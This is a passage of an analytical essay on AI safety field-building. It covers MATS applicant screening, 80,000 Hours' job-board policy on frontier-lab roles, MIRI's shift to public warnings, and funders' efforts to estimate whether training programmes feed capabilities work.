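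According to Transformer, the movement's quiet left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians filled. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Richard Ngo, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, thought that relying on fundraising and back-room deals had also hurt the movement's image, since outsiders can't easily tell good motives from a wish for power.

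The commentator Anton Leicht still prefers expert influence. He fears that a popular movement would campaign about data centres and child safety and drop the risk of extinction. This could well happen, since extinction came last among people's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, but experts working alone would also have little public support for the cause. No one knows whether quiet outreach kept anyone from building AI, because measuring its effect would require comparison with a similar field whose members had sought public attention from the beginning.

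### Choosing whom to admit

A training programme can choose its audience much more precisely than an author can. In 2023 Ryan Kidd described how MATS chose its audience in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, a reply to the complaint that such programmes were sending people into capabilities work.

MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth, in AI safety chat groups, on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and on job boards run by 80,000 Hours and an introductory safety course. It paid its scholars significantly less than the median scholar could have earned as an intern in industry, though much more than a comparable academic salary. Applicants had to know as much as someone who had finished the introductory course and answer difficult questions about AI safety. One month into the in-person phase, each scholar had to submit a plan that named a specific danger from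 AI and explained how their research would reduce it.

These barriers are a greater burden for people who mainly want a job at a frontier lab than for applicants already worried about AI risk. The first group loses money by taking the grant and has to study a danger that doesn't interest them. Worried applicants have probably done the reading, and may be comparing the grant with a doctoral stipend.

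The barriers also keep out people MATS would like to have. About 10% of its scholars had already finished a doctorate, and MATS wanted that share to be higher. But it advertised inside the community and relied on the community to reach senior researchers, which it didn't think was happening. Low pay is a bigger obstacle for people with children or debts, however worried about AI they are.

One commenter called all of these measures counterproductive, arguing that everybody already knew AI was the best field for anyone who wanted money, influence or status, so MATS could hardly be the reason somebody went into it. MATS agreed that it was very unlikely to be adding to the hype, and this was a large factor in its decision to advertise the summer 2023 programme on Twitter and on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. It had expected this advertising to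 bring somewhat weaker applicants, but at first few people came from those sources.

MATS continued to screen applicants for motivation, however. It offered a fairly simple way to get mentoring from scientists at the leading labs, which would attract ambitious researchers with no interest in reducing risk. It also didn't want to train the founders of "AI safety" projects that only made AI easier to sell, which it feared might mislead investors and the public. This seems the right response to the objection. Hype makes it pointless to hide a programme from people who already want to work in AI, but it also increases the number of applicants who want the mentoring and don't care about the mission.

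As MATS became much more popular, its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In a discussion in late 2025, Kidd said that mentors' ratings and coding test scores had also risen, and saw this as evidence that the programme was choosing better people. Oliver Habryka thought the opposite was obvious. He said that half of the participants finished the programme unable to really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. He thought a falling acceptance rate was to be expected if more people were trying to get in for the wrong reasons.

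Both men could be right about the figures, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 80% of committed applicants and 40% of careerists pass a screening question about AI risk. If 10 of every 100 applicants are careerists, 72 committed people and 4 careerists pass, so careerists are about 5% of those who pass. If the programme becomes famous and half the applicants are careerists, 40 committed people and 20 careerists pass, so careerists are a third of those who pass. A hard coding test afterwards would lower the acceptance rate and raise the technical standard, but it wouldn't remove careerists in particular.

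Kidd thought Habryka's claim about half the participants was wrong. He agreed that the average participant now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, but thought this was good because most mentors wanted people who could carry out research. Someone who had attended two intakes a few years apart found the claim "sadly somewhat true". They said most participants were very worried about the danger, but they had met people in the later intake who seemed never to have thought about it. They suggested testing applicants, without internet access, on basic questions such as why training by reward might make a system seek power. They also wanted the website to say that AI could kill everyone, which might put off people who only wanted something for their CV.

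One mentor doubted that concern about extinction was the right trait to select for in technical researchers. He preferred people who wanted to understand deeply how intelligence works. Such people might do excellent safety research, but the description also fits the DeepMind co-founders Hassabis and Legg. A programme that selected for curiosity alone would have little to prevent it from training people who go on to found another AI lab.

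The ratio of eight alumni in safety to one in capabilities can't show whether the screening works, because it covers only people who passed. MATS could compare alumni's answers at admission with their later jobs to see whether the less worried ones went into capabilities more often. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### Advice about jobs at the labs

80,000 Hours influences where people go after training through its career guides, advisers and public job board. At first it was fairly positive about working at the labs. In June 2023, its guide *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* called lab work an important option with great potential for career growth, while warning that some roles could do substantial harm. The job board also listed some lab jobs outside safety. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the guide, said in February 2024 that a lab could be the best career step for some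 readers, "even in non-safety roles".

People were meant to build skills and contacts at a lab and use them for safety later, the plan that Nick Joseph of Anthropic doubted. In a Twitter poll with 140 votes, 55% said they hadn't known the board included jobs for this reason and thought it mattered. The voters were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence of what the board's users believed. Staff replied that they couldn't label each job as useful for either impact or training, because almost every job offered both, and rewrote their explanations instead. The poll's author called the problem mostly resolved in September 2023, but wrote in August 2026 that the board looked misleading again.

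OpenAI's conduct in 2024 led to a bigger dispute. The leaders of its Superalignment team left that May, and the public learned that the company had used departing employees' equity to stop them criticising it. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, called the company manipulative and reckless, and argued that effective altruist organisations should stop giving it free recruitment help. Raemon would also have dropped Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case for that was less clear.

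The board's manager had also lost confidence in OpenAI. The board now listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs, a small percentage of those the company advertised. He defended listing the security jobs because even a reckless company's models shouldn't leak to its competitors, an argument Raemon thought reasonable.

The argument about safety jobs was harder to settle, because OpenAI decides what to call them. Raemon guessed a 60% chance that one advertised alignment job was really capabilities work, and asked how 80,000 Hours would know if the label was false. The manager said he would change his mind about a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or rewrote its stated goal to focus less on safety. These are real tests, but someone who took the job might spend a year making models more useful before the team failed one.

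Another participant asked what the listing achieved even if the job was good. OpenAI was the best-known AI company in the world, so anyone who heard of its vacancies only through 80,000 Hours was unlikely to be an important safety researcher. The listing would mainly reassure people who were hesitating, because the board seemed to vouch for the job. This was the best argument for removing the listing, and it applies to listings from every famous lab.

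Others proposed a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to endorse. Habryka was wary of leaving out good recommendations just because they might look bad, and wanted the board to give blunt warnings about particular companies instead. 80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI listings and reworded the warning attached to them.

Its written advice became more cautious too. Koehler (2024) announced a rewrite of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), saying that events since the original had made the organisation more concerned about the labs. The article's overall recommendation became "it's complicated". It still suggested safety research, security, and work on a company's safety policies. It advised against jobs making models more powerful, along with sales, marketing, fundraising and most other jobs that help the company grow, unless readers trusted the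 leadership enough to "feel awesome" about the company's success.

80,000 Hours also rejected the excuse that somebody else would do the job anyway. A company makes an offer to the candidate it expects to do best, so if the work is harmful, the next candidate would probably do less harm. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of talent, so each additional person increases what they can do. 80,000 Hours advised people who did join to keep friends outside the company, to be financially ready to quit, and to notice if their job changed. It had heard of companies suggesting that applicants for safety jobs try out for other roles.

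By 2026, 80,000 Hours' policy was to list no capabilities jobs at frontier companies. Its job board manager said he would not list a job he thought was harmful, even if a conscientious person might do it less harmfully. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours told users that a listing endorsed the job, not the employer. For familiar organisations and types of job, its staff normally spent less than a minute looking at the details of a vacancy. That is little time for a decision that can depend on what a team does, particularly when the labs give many different jobs the same title.

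*Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (80,000 Hours, July 2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because powerful AI might arrive within five years. The board would keep listing junior jobs in those fields, partly because they can prepare people to work on AI. Since an earlier change of focus in 2025, about 88% of users had clicked only or mostly on jobs related to AI.

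Concentrating on AI makes it more important to sort the jobs correctly. A doctor who moves from public health to AI safety may do more good than before by staying in safety, but one who later drifts into a product team has left public health only to add to capabilities work. The click figures measure what interests users, but not who got hired or what they did next, so they aren't evidence of whether the stricter listings keep people out of capabilities work.

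Some advisers reject the distinction between good and bad lab jobs. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called all of the labs' work "net irresponsible". It argued that no lab had a workable plan for aligning AI smarter than people, and that one more researcher was unlikely to change that and might have to leave any important discovery behind on quitting. Advice to avoid every lab job is easier to follow than 80,000 Hours' advice and doesn't rely on accurate job titles, but it would also empty the labs of people working on security and safety.

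### Calling for a halt

MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, has changed both its message and its audience. In 2023 it took up policy and public communication alongside its research, explaining that ChatGPT and other developments had made many groups, including policymakers, willing to discuss extinction, and that governments now seemed more likely to regulate AI effectively. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it expected policy and communication to matter more than its research from then on. In a 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky had predicted that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions.

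He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI described the book and its publicity as something it had "never tried before". In 2026 Soares spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's office, and the two men met Senator Bernie Sanders.

MIRI said it made the turn because of the chance of government action, not because it worried about recruiting builders. But the new message might well recruit fewer of them. Altman's 2015 argument for starting a lab works only if a careful lab is safer than its rival, a margin written as g − n in the earlier formula. For a reader who believes the title of the 2025 book, that everyone dies if "anyone" builds it, the margin is zero and there is no reason to start a careful lab.

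However, a reader may accept that superintelligence is close and enormously powerful but think Yudkowsky is too gloomy about controlling it. That reader has the same reasons to build superintelligence that Altman had. Anthropic's argument that a lab can help from second place, by doing research that others copy, also applies unless the reader is persuaded that such research won't work.

The change of audience probably matters as much as the change of message. In 2013 Yudkowsky was trying to attract people who could do technical research, and those people could also have built AI. A book tour, a protest and a meeting with a senator mostly reach people without those skills. John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore, learned about AI risk from Yudkowsky's TIME article and now runs organisations that campaign about it. He says his technical skills end at editing video, so his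 move into campaigning did not take a researcher away from an AI lab.

A little evidence about readers with the right skills comes from the participant who attended two MATS intakes, whose poll of the later one found that a significant minority had pre-ordered the 2025 book. These people were training for safety research, which many would go on to do inside the labs that Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop. They had applied before the book came out, so it can't have drawn them in, and the poll didn't ask what they planned to do afterwards. A proper test, which none of the evidence so far comes close to, would follow technically trained readers of both kinds of warning for several years and compare how many went to train models.

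The new message has had problems too. The protest outside Anthropic drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, so warnings of extinction alone do not yet attract large crowds. In April 2026 police arrested a twenty-year-old man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at Altman's house. He had written about extinction and had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. Transformer pointed out that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe had led to less violence than one might expect if such warnings reliably radicalised people, and argued that political organising gives frightened people something better to do. One case can't show whether extinction warnings radicalise people, but the risk is new to a movement that used to speak mostly to researchers.

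### Deciding what to fund

Funders can change outreach and selection across many programmes at once by choosing which ones to fund. Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grant-making capacity, and its grantees include MATS, BlueDot Impact, 80,000 Hours, university groups and Constellation.

Bergal argues that field-building should grow. If one person can persuade an equally talented friend to spend a career on safety, the two will do nearly twice what the first could do alone. She thinks the surveys and career stories show that persuading people is easier than one might expect. In 2021 she was splitting her time between funding field-building and funding technical research, and she moved entirely to field-building because she thought it was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She now thinks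 that many people whom safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, are about to hire would do more good by starting or helping to lead field-building programmes.

Some people objected that AI might arrive too soon for new recruits to matter. One expected that about half of the people starting in the next year would always be worse at research than AI systems. Bergal replied that she had often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved, though she agreed that programmes for school pupils made less sense. Another supporter of expansion expected Anthropic's staff to give large sums to AI safety, which would leave the field with more money than good people to spend it on. If so, profits from capabilities work will pay to train people, some of whom will work at the labs.

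Bergal guards against harm mainly by backing thoughtful people who know the field well and judging each programme by the group it affects. 80,000 Hours thinks harm is less common than benefit partly because people notice when advice doesn't suit them. That protects poorly against capabilities work, because someone who moves to a well-paid, interesting job training models may find that it suits them.

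Replying to Bergal, Habryka proposed a different test, which asks whether a programme is largely moving people to places where the incentives favour "building more powerful AI systems" or gaining personal power. The alternative is to put people where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some concern for accuracy. He said he had no one-sentence rule that could replace judgement.

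His test classifies people by what their employer rewards, whereas the MATS ratio classifies them by what they do, and the results can be very different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of a programme's 100 graduates do safety work and 10 do capabilities work, and that 30 of the 80 work inside frontier labs. Classified by job, the programme has a ratio of eight to one. If the 30 are counted with the capabilities workers instead, the ratio falls to 50 to 40. Programmes that train journalists would do much better on Habryka's test than on a count of safety researchers. But most of the field trains researchers. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that run programmes, estimated that about 2,000 people would do AI safety research fellowships in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships of other kinds.

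Whether the 30 belong on the bad side depends on how much safety work inside labs achieves. Habryka said in 2025 that the world would be no further behind on safety if the people doing applied safety work at the labs had never gone there. He thought that Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was about as aligned as Anthropic's models, and that working at a lab put pressure on people to understate the danger. Kidd disagreed, and wanted more people working on safety both at Anthropic and at Kimi's developer. Similar behaviour in today's models is weak evidence for Habryka's view, because a Chinese lab can copy published safety methods invented at American labs. His point about pressure is stronger, because it doesn't depend on whether the research is good.

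Kidd also counted organisations. He knew of two start-ups that had come out of AI safety and sold simulated training tasks to AI developers, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. One of the start-ups was Mechanize, whose founders argued that AI's course was inevitable. Habryka replied that selling such tasks had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one or two years. A count at the end of 2027 could test that prediction using only a list of companies and their founders' backgrounds.

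A funder could also ask its grantees how many of their participants went into capabilities work. 80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot has taught more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time on AI safety. It calculates that if the courses made each of them only about 10% more likely to do so, BlueDot deserves credit for nearly 100 careers. By the same calculation, if 5% of the other 6,000 (an invented figure) now train models, and the courses made that 10% more likely too, BlueDot has also added 30 people to capabilities work, or about one for every three it added to safety. Whether that is good enough depends on the net-neutral ratio, but BlueDot could replace the 5% with a real figure by looking up its former students, as its founders did for the 2022 course.
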